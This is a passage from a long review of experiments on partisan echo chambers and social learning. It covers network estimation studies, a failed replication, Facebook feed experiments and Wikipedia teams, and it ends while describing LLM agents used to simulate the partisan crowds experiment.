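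An answer counted as correct if it lay below the last point on the graph. Across the main and additional trials, 60.6 percent of conservatives and 74.1 percent of liberals started out correct. In the control groups, thinking again raised the share by only 3.1 percentage points among conservatives and 4.7 points among liberals. In the bipartisan networks without cues, 88.3 percent of conservatives were correct by their third answer. Guilbeault and his co-authors concluded that both kinds of cue reduced learning and preserved the divide between the two sides, and that the logos had the stronger effect.

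That conclusion depends on how one measures learning. The supplement also gives the distance between people's forecasts and NASA's figure. The table shows how far the average distance fell, in millions of square kilometres.

| Condition | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Revising alone | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Bipartisan, average only | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Bipartisan, average and party logos | 0.56 | 0.47 |
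| Bipartisan, average and neighbours' ideologies | 0.57 | 0.58 |

By this measure, conservatives improved as much with cues as without, and liberals improved more with cues. One network with a large increase in error pulls down the liberal figure without cues, where the median was 0.35. The researchers point out that conservatives beat the control groups by a statistically significant margin only in the networks without cues (P = 0.05, against 0.12 in each of the other two conditions). But the three gains were nearly identical, so this difference in significance is weak evidence that the cues had any effect.

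The two measures can disagree because the share of correct answers changes only when someone's estimate crosses the last point on the graph. If that point is 5 and the truth is 4, a conservative who moves from 6 to 5.1 has removed almost half of their error but still counts as wrong, while one who moves from 5.1 to 4.9 counts as newly correct. The three kinds of bipartisan network ran in different periods, each with its own control groups, so comparing them also means comparing people recruited at different times.

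A further test, with 677 new participants, better isolated the effect of the labels. The researchers showed everyone four planted answers and their average. Two answers were above the last point on the graph and two were equally far below it. Some participants also saw ideology labels, conservative for the two higher answers and liberal for the two lower ones. Conservatives who saw no labels corrected the direction of their answers significantly often (P = 0.02), but those who saw labels did not (P = 0.21). Liberals improved with or without labels.

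The four planted answers initially averaged exactly the value of the last point on the graph, so no one could have crossed that point by moving only part of the way towards the average. Some of the conservatives who switched direction probably did more than average the answers, perhaps by considering which of the four looked more plausible. A party label gives them a reason not to make that judgement.

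Hidden affiliations may also help explain why only partners from the opposing side improved people's accuracy in the Argentine fact-checking experiment. Espina Mairal and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner shared their politics. People might have learned less from a partner they knew was an opponent.

### Networks with only one side

Guilbeault and his co-authors also ran ten homogeneous networks without cues, five all-conservative and five all-liberal, which they describe in the supplement. Each network had 40 people, each with four neighbours. These networks come closest to the partisan crowds experiment, which came out a year later.

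At the first answer, 59.2 percent of the conservatives and 74.8 percent of the liberals in these networks were correct. By the third answer, the conservatives had reached 71.3 percent, a gain of about 12 points, compared with 3 in the control groups. The liberals ended 10.2 points ahead of the liberals in the control groups, which was clearly significant, but the conservatives' lead over their own control groups was not significant (P = 0.26).

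The share of correct answers rose among conservatives who talked only to each other. It would have fallen if these conversations had amplified their bias, so the most natural reading is a weak correction, though the data cannot firmly separate this from the improvement people make by thinking again. Guilbeault and his co-authors describe the result more pessimistically, as preliminary evidence that communication in conservative echo chambers "can fail to eliminate bias". This is also true, since 29 percent of the conservatives were still wrong at the end.

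Five networks are too few to settle the matter. The researchers used a signed-rank test, which ranks the networks by how much they changed and calculates how often chance alone would produce a pattern of rises and falls at least as lopsided. If communication has no effect, all 2⁵ = 32 patterns of rises and falls are equally likely. The two most lopsided, five rises and five falls, have a combined probability of 2/32, or 0.0625. An exact two-sided test therefore cannot give a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, however much the five networks improve.

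The reported P values also suggest how the individual networks did. The conservatives' value was 0.125, which an exact test gives when four networks improve and the fifth worsens by less than any of the others improved. The liberals' value was 0.057, which is below the smallest value an exact test can give, so it must come from an approximation. The standard approximation gives roughly that value when all five networks improve. The supplement's contrast between liberals, who showed signs of social learning, and conservatives, who did not, may therefore reflect a different result in only one network out of five.

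The experiment was also a mild test of echo chambers, because most of the conservatives were right from the beginning. In Yang and Grenier's work on yes-or-no questions, groups improved when more than half of their members started out right and got worse when fewer than half did. Sea ice forecasts are numbers, but if three in five members predict the right direction, most of the group is still pushing the others toward it. A party in which only one person in five read the graph correctly would be a harder test.

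The gap between the two sides does not seem to have shrunk either. It was about 16 points at the first answer. If liberals in the control groups started near the overall liberal average and gained 4.7 points, they finished at about 79 percent. That would put liberals in the homogeneous networks at about 89 percent and the final gap at about 18 points. In the partisan crowds experiment, by contrast, the parties moved closer together while members of each heard only from their own side.

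Conservatives did much better in the bipartisan networks without cues, reaching 88.3 percent against 71.3 percent among themselves (P = 0.02). Liberals did equally well in both settings. Since liberals were more often right about this graph, conservatives saw a better average in mixed networks and liberals saw a slightly worse one. Mixing may have helped conservatives because it put them next to better-informed people, whatever their politics. On a question that conservatives answer better, liberals could be the ones to benefit.

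### A failed replication

The sea ice experiment has since failed a retest. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, started from 41 social science experiments that used Mechanical Turk and appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* between 2015 and 2018. After 162 social scientists bet on which results would hold up, the team repeated the 12 experiments the bettors trusted most, the 12 they trusted least, and two drawn at random from the rest, one of which was the sea ice study.

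The project retested one finding from each paper. For the sea ice study, it compared two treatments, counting each network as one observation. The original comparison had 24 observations, which matches two sets of 12 groups from the main experiment and rules out the ten homogeneous networks. The retest used 56 networks, 28 for each treatment. The team planned for 40 people in each network but, according to the supplement to *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, struggled to recruit and keep enough people at once. The final sample was 2,001 participants, with a median of 37 per network and a minimum of 30.

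The project chose sample sizes that gave it a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect two-thirds as large as the original. When retested, neither of the two randomly drawn studies produced a significant effect in the original direction, and both new effects differed significantly from the originals. Across all the failed retests, the new effects averaged about 3 percent of the originals. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the project's retest as the only replication of *Social learning and partisan bias in the interpretation of climate trends* and records it as failed.

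Failures of this kind are common. Holzmeister's team retested 26 results, and 14 of them (54 percent) held up. The new effects averaged 45 percent of the size of the originals. Results held up 83 percent of the time among the studies that bettors trusted most and 33 percent of the time among those they trusted least.

Holzmeister et al. warn that the outcome of retesting one result may not apply to the others in the same paper. Still, the original bipartisan networks now look like an unreliable benchmark, and the 17-point advantage they gave conservatives over the homogeneous networks deserves less confidence than its P value suggests. The retest provides no evidence on whether conservatives correct themselves among other conservatives, and no one appears to have repeated the homogeneous networks with this graph.

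### Choosing like-minded advisers

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided who heard whom. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, let participants choose whom to hear from on a task unrelated to politics. Participants judged whether coloured shapes were "blaps", a made-up category. Shapes were assigned to the category at random, so nobody could learn to recognise a blap and participants scored about 50 percent.

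During a learning stage, participants alternated between judging shapes and agreeing or disagreeing with political statements. After each answer they saw the response of one of four "sources", each represented by a picture of an animal. They thought the sources were earlier participants, but the researchers had programmed them. Two sources agreed with the participant on 80 percent of the political statements, and two agreed on 20 percent. Within each pair, one source judged 80 percent of the shapes correctly and the other judged 50 percent correctly.

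In the next stage, participants judged 120 new shapes. For each shape, they could choose one of two sources and see its answer before finalising their own. They expected a bonus for performing well. Someone with no preference would have picked each source 25 percent of the time.

| Source | How often participants chose it | Rated competence at shapes (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar politics, right 80% of the time | 33% | 75 |
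| Similar politics, right 50% of the time | 30% | 69 |
| Different politics, right 80% of the time | 24% | 63 |
| Different politics, right 50% of the time | 13% | 56 |

Both accuracy and political similarity mattered to participants, but similarity mattered slightly more. They gave the two politically similar sources 63 percent of their choices and the two accurate sources 57 percent. They chose a like-minded source that was guessing more often than an accurate one from the other side (30 versus 24 percent of choices, P = 0.038), and rated the guesser as more competent. The preference was modest, but the researchers found the same pattern in a second sample.

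An accurate source was available in five of the six possible pairs, so someone who always chose the more accurate source and copied it would be right 75 percent of the time. Choosing at random and copying would give 65 percent. Copying the sources in the proportions that participants actually chose them would give 67 percent, so participants who had watched all four sources at work would have gained little from that knowledge.

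In Hahn's simulations, agents trusted sources who agreed with them about the claim in question. Marks and his colleagues found that trust can also spread from politics to a subject on which participants have no opinion they would want confirmed. The sources agreed with participants on about half of the shapes, so agreement about shapes cannot explain the ratings. The choice results are limited to the 97 of 154 participants who had correctly identified which sources resembled them, and people who pay less attention to other people's politics may be less swayed by it.

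Part of the effect seems to come from a mistaken belief about sources' competence. Marks and his colleagues found that participants' ratings of competence statistically accounted for some, but not all, of the link between political similarity and choice. Telling people how accurate their sources are may therefore not fully solve the problem.

Bauer, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Group Identity and Belief Formation*, recruited 1,005 Americans a week before the 2020 presidential election and brought them back three months later to guess whether an urn held more green or more yellow marbles. Before answering, participants could see the guesses of Democrats or Republicans who had drawn marbles from the urn. They spent almost twice as much of their money to avoid guesses from the other party as to avoid guesses from their own, and gave guesses from their own party 33 percent more weight. Half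 of the participants were told, truthfully, that Democrats and Republicans were equally accurate, but they still favored their own party.

Bauer and his co-authors call this preference "source utility", meaning that people care where information comes from, regardless of how useful it is. They had seen something similar in the first part of the study, where participants forecast public health and unemployment figures. Almost 40 percent were willing to pay to avoid reading news articles from the opposing political side. When the researchers removed the outlets' names, spending on avoidance halved, from 14.9 to 7.4 percent. Hiding the names did not change how much the articles affected people's forecasts once they had read them, so the label mainly influenced what people were willing to read.

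The extra weight on fellow partisans makes a like-minded group correct itself faster if it already tends to do so, and go wrong faster if it tends towards amplification. If everyone sees the group mean and every social weight rises by a third, the mean moves a third further in the same direction. The preference matters more in a mixed group, where it makes each side listen mostly to itself even though the other side's answers are available.

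### Forecasting the 2020 election

In *Partisan biases in social information use*, Molleman, Gradassi and colleagues (2021) measured how much weight people give to fellow partisans' answers to a numerical political question. In the week before the 2020 presidential election, 116 Democrats and 105 Republicans forecast how 100 votes would divide between the two parties in each of 20 states. After each forecast, they saw one earlier participant's forecast, knowing that person's party, and could revise their own. The researchers paid participants for accuracy and preregistered the design.

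Democrats' first forecasts were 4.2 percentage points more favourable to their own party than Republicans' were. In most rounds, the forecast participants saw differed from their own by 15 to 18 points. In 88 percent of cases, their revised forecast fell between the two, as the averaging model predicts. The average social weight was 0.29.

People revised their forecasts more towards those of fellow partisans than towards those of opponents. They also revised more when the other forecast was more favourable to their party than their own, whoever had made it. In an unplanned analysis of each party separately, both tendencies appeared mainly among Republicans.

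The preference for fellow partisans was small. Republicans gave Republican forecasts a social weight 0.033 higher than Democratic ones. When the other forecast is 16 percentage points away, that amounts to about half a point. Among Democrats, the difference in weight was even smaller and not statistically significant.

The preference for good news is a greater threat to a like-minded group. Suppose two Republicans forecast 45 and 55 Republican votes in a state, and each sees their average, 50. That is good news for the first and bad news for the second. If their social weights are 0.32 for good news and 0.26 for bad news, their new forecasts are 46.6 and 53.7, and the group mean rises to 50.15. Over further rounds it approaches 50.5 as the two come to agree. If the Republicans were too optimistic at the start, this amplifies their error, even if neither is stubborn about being wrong.

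The drift depends on differences between members, so it fades as the group converges. In this example it adds half a point to a disagreement that started at 10. The effect would be larger if people moved only towards good news, since the whole group would end up at the forecast of its most optimistic member. The participants in this study were far from that extreme. Each saw one forecast per state and revised once, and Molleman and his co-authors leave open what happens when such biases compound over many rounds.

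### Sampling crime figures

Derreumaux's two studies of gun policy let participants choose sources on a question that divides the parties. Participants read that some states had made guns easier to obtain about a year earlier and that violent crime there had previously run at 441 to 451 incidents per 100,000 people, and then estimated the new rate. The figures were invented, and the correct answer was 446, so the policy had made no difference.

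In the first study, with 503 participants after exclusions, Democrats initially guessed 525 on average and Republicans 432. Participants could then look up the crime rates of as many individual counties as they liked. Afterwards the averages were 451 and 438, so the gap had shrunk from 93 to 14, and the median error was 80 percent smaller. Letting partisans see the data helped far more than peer averaging has in any of the network experiments.

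Next, half of the participants saw what they believed was the average estimate of ten other people, and their answers improved further compared with those of people who only reconsidered. Derreumaux had in fact generated the averages by computer, with each simulated "person" looking at seven counties and reporting their mean without bias. The experiment therefore shows that people will use a good average when they get one, but not whether a group of partisans would produce one.

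Participants responded selectively even to unbiased averages. Those who disliked guns moved closer to the truth when the average was higher than their own estimate of crime, but tended to move away from the truth when it was lower. This resembles the preference for good news in the election study, although for opponents of guns the welcome news is a higher crime rate, which supports their view of the policy.

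The second study tested the effect of choosing whom to consult. Of its 501 participants, some again looked up crime rates, while others looked up estimates labelled as coming from Democrats or Republicans. Derreumaux drew these estimates at random around 453 for Democrats and 437 for Republicans, close to each party's average estimate after seeing the data in the first study.

Three-quarters of the people who consulted estimates began with their own party's. Overall, they looked at an average of 6.6 estimates from their own side and 6.0 from the other. Their error fell by 75 percent, compared with 87.6 percent for those who looked up the crime rates. People who started with their own party ended up an average of 39 points from the truth, compared with 28 points for those who started with the other party.

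Derreumaux attributes the smaller gain to this lopsided sampling, but the imbalance looks too slight to explain much of it. A Democrat who consulted the two parties in those average proportions would have seen figures averaging 445.4, compared with 445 for someone who consulted both equally. Even a Democrat who ignored Republicans would have seen an average of about 453, only 7 above the truth. People also chose which party to consult first, so those who started with their own may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how carefully they worked.

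Noise is a more likely cause of the shortfall. The county crime rates had a standard deviation of 20. Derreumaux spread out the partisan estimates so that the 16-point gap between the parties' averages equalled half a standard deviation, which makes the standard deviation 32. People also looked at fewer partisan estimates, 12 on average against 17 crime rates. The typical error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations, or about 9 for the partisan estimates and 5 for the crime rates. The errors that remained had nearly the same ratio, at 25 percent of the original for the partisan estimates and 12.4 percent for the crime rates. Consulting unbiased strangers whose estimates were equally scattered might have produced much the same shortfall.

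The study therefore gives little support to the idea that choosing to consult one's own side does serious harm. Like-minded advice seems to have corrected people because the advisers were better informed than they were. The available estimates were close to those of people who had already looked at the evidence, so a Republican who consulted only Republicans still received estimates within 9 points of the truth, whereas Republicans' own first guesses had been 57 points too low.

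Some partisan bias remained. Participants who opposed guns overestimated the crime rate and those who favoured them underestimated it. This bias was clear among people who relied on others' estimates but not significant among those who saw the crime rates, though the difference between these last two groups was only marginally significant (P = 0.08). Derreumaux also suggests that bias may accumulate as estimates pass from one set of people to the next, and proposes a further study in which participants would consult the answers given in this one.

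## Group discussion and real social networks

On Facebook or over dinner, people get arguments and links instead of a peer average, often from friends whose good opinion they want to keep. Psychologists studied conversation among like-minded people long before anyone built networks of peer averages. Their best-known result is that a group tends to move further in the direction it already leaned after a discussion, which looks like the opposite of correction.

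### Group polarization

Psychologists call this shift group polarization. The term refers to a single group becoming more extreme, though two groups that lean in opposite directions will also move apart. The research began in 1961, when James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, noticed that groups made riskier decisions than their members had made alone. Participants in the early studies typically answered questions such as how good a new firm's chances would have to be before an engineer should leave a secure job to join it. Later studies found that groups that started out cautious became more cautious. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) called the pattern a law in *The Law of Group Polarization*.

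One explanation is that the arguments people hear are one-sided. Suppose there are six good arguments for a policy and six against, so someone who knew all twelve would have a balance of zero. Each of six people knows two arguments for the policy and one against, a balance of +1. Together they know all six arguments for it but only two against. If they share everything, each ends up at +4, whereas averaging their opinions would have left them all at +1.

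The other explanation is that people compare themselves with the group. Suppose six people rate a policy 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9 out of 10, and each wants to be at least half a point above the group's average. When they learn that the average is 8, the four who gave it 7 or 8 move to 8.5 and the other two don't change their ratings. The average rises to 8.67 without anyone hearing an argument.

A 1986 review by the psychologist Daniel Isenberg found good evidence for both explanations. Shared arguments seem to matter more when a question has a correct answer and people respond in private, and comparison matters more when the question is one of judgement and people respond in public. The estimation experiments had correct answers and private responses but gave participants no arguments, so neither process was likely to have much effect. Comparison could still affect estimates, since seeing other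 people's numbers is enough to trigger it, but only if leaning in one direction wins approval, as a higher figure for unemployment under Obama might among Republicans.

### Boulder and Colorado Springs

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes the best-known political test, which brought together 63 citizens from two Colorado cities. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples.

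The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010), in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, add that opinions within each side became more alike, and that even the views people gave anonymously became more extreme, so participants were not just changing what they said in front of others. The mean moved as opinions converged, which does not happen under equal-weight averaging.

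The experiment is weaker evidence about the cause. Everyone talked only to their own side, so we cannot separate the effect of talking with like-minded people from the effect of discussing these issues at all. The experiment also has few independent observations, since its 63 participants talked in small groups.

Discussion can push numbers in one direction too. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 citizens eligible for jury service. The juries' dollar awards were systematically higher than the amount the median juror had favoured beforehand. The researchers attributed this to a rhetorical advantage of arguments for higher awards over arguments for lower ones. Averaging may also explain some of the shift. If six jurors favour $50,000, $100,000, $100,000, $200,000, $500,000 and $1 million, the median is $150,000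 but the mean is $325,000, so a jury that took the average would also award more than its median juror favoured.

### Labour and Conservative supporters on Zoom

*The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers* (Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley, 2023) compared like-minded groups with mixed ones, a comparison the Colorado experiment lacked. The researchers recruited 724 Labour and Conservative supporters in Britain for online sessions in late 2021. Participants watched a five-minute video about the Conservative government's New Plan for Immigration, and most then discussed it for half an hour in groups of six to eight. The researchers randomly assigned them to a group from their own party or an evenly mixed one. Facilitators asked everyone for a brief opinion, then let the group talk freely.

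Nobody told participants how the others voted, but most worked it out. In the like-minded groups, 94 percent of Labour supporters and 77 percent of Conservatives thought that most of their group voted the same way. In the mixed groups, about 20 percent thought so.

On a scale from 0 to 10, support for the plan started at 7.8 among Conservatives and 2.2 among Labour supporters. After half an hour of discussion with strangers, Conservatives in like-minded groups had moved 0.54 points towards the plan and Labour supporters 0.65 points away from it, relative to their counterparts in mixed groups. Together these shifts equal 1.19 points, about a fifth of the original gap.

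Another 66 participants watched the video without joining a discussion. Their opinions were within about a quarter of a point of those in the mixed groups, while opinions in the like-minded groups were 0.7 to 0.9 points more extreme. This suggests that most of the shift in policy opinions happened in the like-minded groups, though only 20 of the 66 were Conservatives.

Feelings about the parties changed more in mixed groups than in like-minded ones. The researchers asked people to rate both parties on a 100-point thermometer and measured the difference between the ratings. That difference rose by 2 points after like-minded discussion and fell by 3.2 points after mixed discussion, so more than half of the contrast between the two kinds of group comes from opponents warming to each other slightly. The effect was clearer among Labour supporters, and Hobolt and colleagues tentatively suggest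 that supporters of a party out of power may be more susceptible.

Because participants were assigned at random, who they talked with must have caused these differences. But the experiment covered only one policy, and its participants were better educated and more likely to talk politics than most partisans. The second survey also came straight after the discussion, so it cannot show whether the shift lasted.

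### Extreme is not the same as wrong

These discussions all concerned questions with no right answer, such as how strongly to support an immigration plan or how much to award in damages, so we cannot tell whether the groups became more or less accurate. The results therefore do not directly contradict the estimation experiments, in which like-minded groups moved closer to a known figure.

Group polarization can also make a group more accurate. Suppose that a party's members think, on average, that 60 percent of asylum claims succeed, and that discussion raises their average to 65. If the true figure is 75, the group has become more extreme and more accurate. If it is 40, the same shift has amplified the group's error. Group polarization predicts which way a group will move from its starting point, whereas the revision coefficient depends on the true value.

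Discussion adds risks that simple averaging lacks. A person who knows the right figure has to speak up and give reasons, and the rest of the group will have more arguments ready for the other side. People will also count an argument several times if they don't notice that several friends got it from the same article. But someone who knows the answer can explain it, and an explanation may persuade people who would have ignored a number.

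The rules of the conversation seem to matter a good deal. Groups in political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls do not systematically become more extreme. Sunstein (2000) attributes this to the setting, in which participants receive materials with competing claims of fact and value. Hobolt's team cites other research in which even like-minded groups became less extreme under rules that required respect and openness. If people become more extreme because the arguments they hear are one-sided, supplying the missing arguments should help, even when everyone in the group belongs to the same party.

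### How one-sided real exposure is

Few people live in a fully homogeneous network. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, measured what American adults saw on Facebook between late June and late September 2020. Facebook's own software scored each user's politics from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and each page or group got the average score of its audience. Sources at 0.4 or below counted as liberal and those at 0.6 or above as conservative.

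The median user got 50.4 percent of what they saw from sources on their own side and 14.7 percent from the other side, with the rest from sources in between. Of all users, 20.6 percent got more than three-quarters from their own side, and 23.1 percent got less than a quarter. Daily users were similar, with 21.1 percent getting more than three-quarters from their own side.

Most of this content had nothing to do with politics. Political posts made up 6.9 percent of what the median user saw, and news 6.7 percent. The control group in the team's later experiment saw an average of 267 posts a day. At those rates, about 18 of them would be political, including ten from like-minded sources. The researchers measured the politics of the source and not the slant of the posts themselves, so a like-minded friend's holiday photographs would count as like-minded content.

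Web browsing shows a similar pattern. According to SNS's *Social media and political polarization* (2020), a brief from a Swedish research institute, most Americans do not have highly partisan news diets, and echo chambers have been rare. Television may be a harder case. Doubts about whether partisan channels matter rest partly on surveys that ask people what they watch. In *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) linked viewing records to other data on the same people. They argue that viewers can choose a channel for reasons other than its politics, then get into the habit of watching a slant they don't fully share.

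Averages for the whole public can also hide a sizeable minority. Sunstein argued in an essay for the learning site Fathom that serious polarization can occur even if only some people wall themselves off. Facebook had about 231 million monthly users in the United States at the time, so about one in five is nearly 48 million people.

### Cutting like-minded content on Facebook

Nyhan and colleagues then tested what would happen if people saw less from their own side. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, spanning the presidential election, with 23,377 consenting American users. Half kept their normal feed. For the other half, the team ranked all content from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower, whether or not it was political, and made the reduction as strong as possible without leaving some feeds almost empty.

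| Share of what participants saw | Normal feed | Reduced feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Sources from the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Sources in between | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil content | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| Sources that repeatedly posted misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

Like-minded content fell by about a third. Most of what replaced it came from sources in between rather than from the other side, because the feed draws mainly on accounts that people already follow. Participants clicked on, liked and shared fewer like-minded posts in total, but they were more likely to respond to each one they saw.

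The researchers surveyed participants after the election, while the change was still in force, and compared the two halves on eight measures they had chosen in advance. These included hostility to the other party, how extreme people's views were, their opinions of the candidates, and their belief in false claims. None changed measurably. Seven of the estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The largest, for vote choice and opinions of the candidates, was 0.056, in the direction of more partisan answers.

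The team could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the eight measures, a shift that would take someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. They also tested subgroups, such as people with extreme views or very one-sided feeds, and none of the 272 estimates was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The null result on false claims is less surprising given the absolute numbers. People with a normal feed saw about two posts a day from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation, and people with the reduced feed saw about 1.4. Over three months, the difference was roughly 56 posts out of more than 20,000.

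### What the Facebook experiment leaves open

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that, for an individual, three months of a less one-sided feed did little to political beliefs in late 2020. Nyhan's team lists several reasons not to generalize further. Facebook provides a small part of most people's information, and opinions are hard to shift during a bitter campaign. Participants had also used the site for years, and a three-month experiment cannot undo or measure the effects of that use. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test a more one-sided feed, which might do more harm than a less one-sided feed does good.

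The researchers changed the feeds of scattered individuals, while most of their friends went on reading and posting as before. In the estimation experiments, everyone in a network revised their answers together, so a change in one person's answer altered what their neighbours saw in the next round. The Facebook design would largely miss any effect of echo chambers that builds up through such feedback. To detect it, researchers would need to change the feeds of entire groups of friends.

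Later work suggests that Facebook's "normal" feed may have been unusual during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta, Facebook's owner, made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. In a separate dataset, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 percent during a period that overlapped with the experiment. They were criticizing a sister experiment, run on the same dates, in which Guess and others found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9 percent smaller share of the normal feed than of a chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues think the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of that difference.

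They did not criticise the like-minded experiment directly, but its control group used the same feed. If the emergency changes affected both groups equally, the comparison between them is still fair, but it measures the effect of reducing like-minded content while Facebook was already suppressing some of the worst of it. The effect in an ordinary month could be larger.

### Following the same people over time

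Another way to test the fear is to ask whether people believe more falsehoods when they use social media more. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) surveyed one panel of Americans five times during the 2020 election and another seven times during the Covid-19 pandemic. Before each survey, they chose news stories that had recently spread widely on social media, then asked participants whether the stories' central claims were true. They also had records of the websites and apps used by 624 people in the first panel and 1,010 in the second.

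Each person's score measured how well they told true claims from false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was around 0.75 in both panels. People who said they used YouTube more scored slightly higher in both panels, as did those who reported more Twitter use in the pandemic panel, but recorded time on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram had no significant relation to the score.

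Two earlier panel surveys, reported in *Social media's contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections* (Garrett, 2019), had mixed results. In the first, Garrett surveyed Americans three times during the 2012 campaign about eight false statements, four about Barack Obama and four about Mitt Romney. As people used social media more for politics, their beliefs about Obama became slightly less accurate, especially among strong partisans of either party. Garrett found no such effect for beliefs about Romney. In the 2016 survey, which asked about campaign issues, he found no overall effect, but Facebook users became more accurate relative to people who used only other platforms.

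The Obama result is fragile. Garrett used a 90 percent confidence interval, from −0.120 to −0.003, and the usual 95 percent interval would probably have included zero. Garrett says the heaviest users could be almost half a point less accurate than non-users on a five-point scale, but the middle of the interval implies a difference of about a quarter of a point. The finding about strong partisans still matters because the estimation experiments depend on how such people revise their estimates.

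Panels of this kind compare each person with themselves at other times, which removes the influence of stable factors such as education or temperament. They cannot remove the influence of things that change along with social media use. For example, a scandal might lead people to use Twitter more in the same week that television coverage misleads them. Li and colleagues also measured how much time people spent on a platform, but not whom they encountered there, so their result provides little evidence about users with one-sided feeds.

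Experiments that pay people to leave Facebook can establish causation, but they remove everything on the site at once. Li's team summarises two such experiments. In 2018, people who left for a month became less accurate in their political knowledge. In 2020, those who left knew less about current events but were better at telling true claims from false ones, and they believed three false claims slightly less. The title of a later field experiment, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, states its main findings. These results are consistent with Facebook spreading both news and falsehoods, in a balance that may differ from one election to the next.

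### Influence or choice of friends

Friends who agree about politics may have persuaded each other, or they may have become friends because they agreed. Wang, Lizardo and Hachen (2020), in *Neither influence nor selection*, tried to separate the two among 679 University of Notre Dame students from two cohorts, which started in 2011 and 2015. Over four semesters, the students placed themselves on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, while their phones logged whom they called and texted. The researchers fitted a model in which opinions and ties change together to estimate both processes at once.

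Neither process explained the changes. Political orientation was mostly stable, and party was the best predictor of change. Republicans became more conservative whoever their contacts were. An earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite did find influence among students, but no sign that they chose like-minded friends.

The result is a reason not to infer influence just because similar people cluster in a network. But the study covered only ties among participants, so it left out students' families and most of their other friends. It also counted text messages as ties even when they had nothing to do with politics. Because the researchers asked only for a general political label, the study could have missed students persuading one another about particular facts.

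### Mixed teams on Wikipedia

Wikipedia editors argue at length over what an article should say, and the result is public. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied editors of English-language articles on politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative) based on how much text they had added to articles about American liberalism and American conservatism. They then measured the spread of scores among each article's editors and rated the article's quality with a program that used only its content.

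Articles by politically mixed teams were better in politics, social issues and science, and articles whose editors leaned to one side on average were worse. The comparison controlled for article length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. A one-unit increase in the spread of editors' political leanings multiplied the odds of a higher quality rating by about 19 for political articles and by about 2 for articles on social issues and science.

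The odds ratio of 19 is so large because it is for a one-unit increase in spread. The researchers measured spread as variance, which reaches 1 only if half of the editors sit at one extreme and half at the other. The variance across all editors of political articles was 0.04, and an increase of that size would raise the odds by about 12 percent.

The articles' discussion pages suggest how mixed teams worked. Editors on these teams argued more, but with fewer toxic outbursts. They kept to a narrower set of topics, used a wider vocabulary, and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, such as the requirement to write from a neutral point of view. This resembles the deliberative polls, where the setting forces people to deal with the other side's claims.

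The study is observational, so other explanations remain. Editors chose which articles to work on, and a good article on an important subject may attract people from both sides. The measure of editors' politics is also rough, as its correlation with their stated party was 0.35 among only 28 survey respondents. A high-quality article may also be inaccurate, since it can be well organised and have plenty of references but still contain mistakes.

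Shi and colleagues compared teams only with other teams, so one-sided teams may still improve on what their members would have written alone.

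## AI agents given the partisan crowds experiment

Running these experiments with people is slow and costly, especially when every group needs 35 members of one party online at the same time. Having a large language model (LLM) play all the participants is cheaper. Chuang and colleagues did this with the partisan crowds experiment, in work first posted in 2023 and published in 2024. Each participant was an LLM agent, a copy of the model prompted to act as one member of a group and to remember the earlier rounds.

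### The set-up

The researchers used GPT-3.5, the model then behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Vicuna-33B, an open-source model. Each run had one network of 35 agents playing Democrats and another of 35 playing Republicans. As in the human experiment, every agent had four neighbours from its own party and gave three answers to each of eight factual questions. They ran each version 12 times, which gave about 20,000 answers per version.

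Agents read in the prompt that a more accurate final answer would earn them more money and that the players whose average they saw were all Democrats or all Republicans. The people in the original experiment saw an average without a party label.

The researchers varied the persona and whether they asked for step-by-step reasoning before the estimate or for the estimate alone. A simple persona was a single line, such as "a typical Democrat in the USA". A detailed persona was a short biography written by GPT-4, such as that of Isabella Johnson, a 67-year-old retired teacher and strong Democrat from Portland who likes birdwatching.

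Each party had only 35 biographies, so all 12 runs used the same ones. The differences between runs come from randomness in the model's output and give little evidence of how a different set of Republicans would have behaved.

### Three measures

The first measure is the change in group error between the first and third rounds:

group error = 100 × |group mean − true value| / |true value|

change in group error = error in round 3 − error in round 1

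Unemployment was 4.9 percent at the end of 2016. A group whose mean estimate fell from 7.35 to 5.88 percent would start with an error of 50 percent and end with one of 20 percent, a change of −30 percentage points. A negative change means the group's estimate became more accurate.

Partisan bias is the partisan gap as a percentage of the true value, averaged over the three rounds. It is positive when the gap runs in the same direction as it does among people and negative when reversed.

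The third measure combines the other two:

human likeness = partisan bias − change in group error

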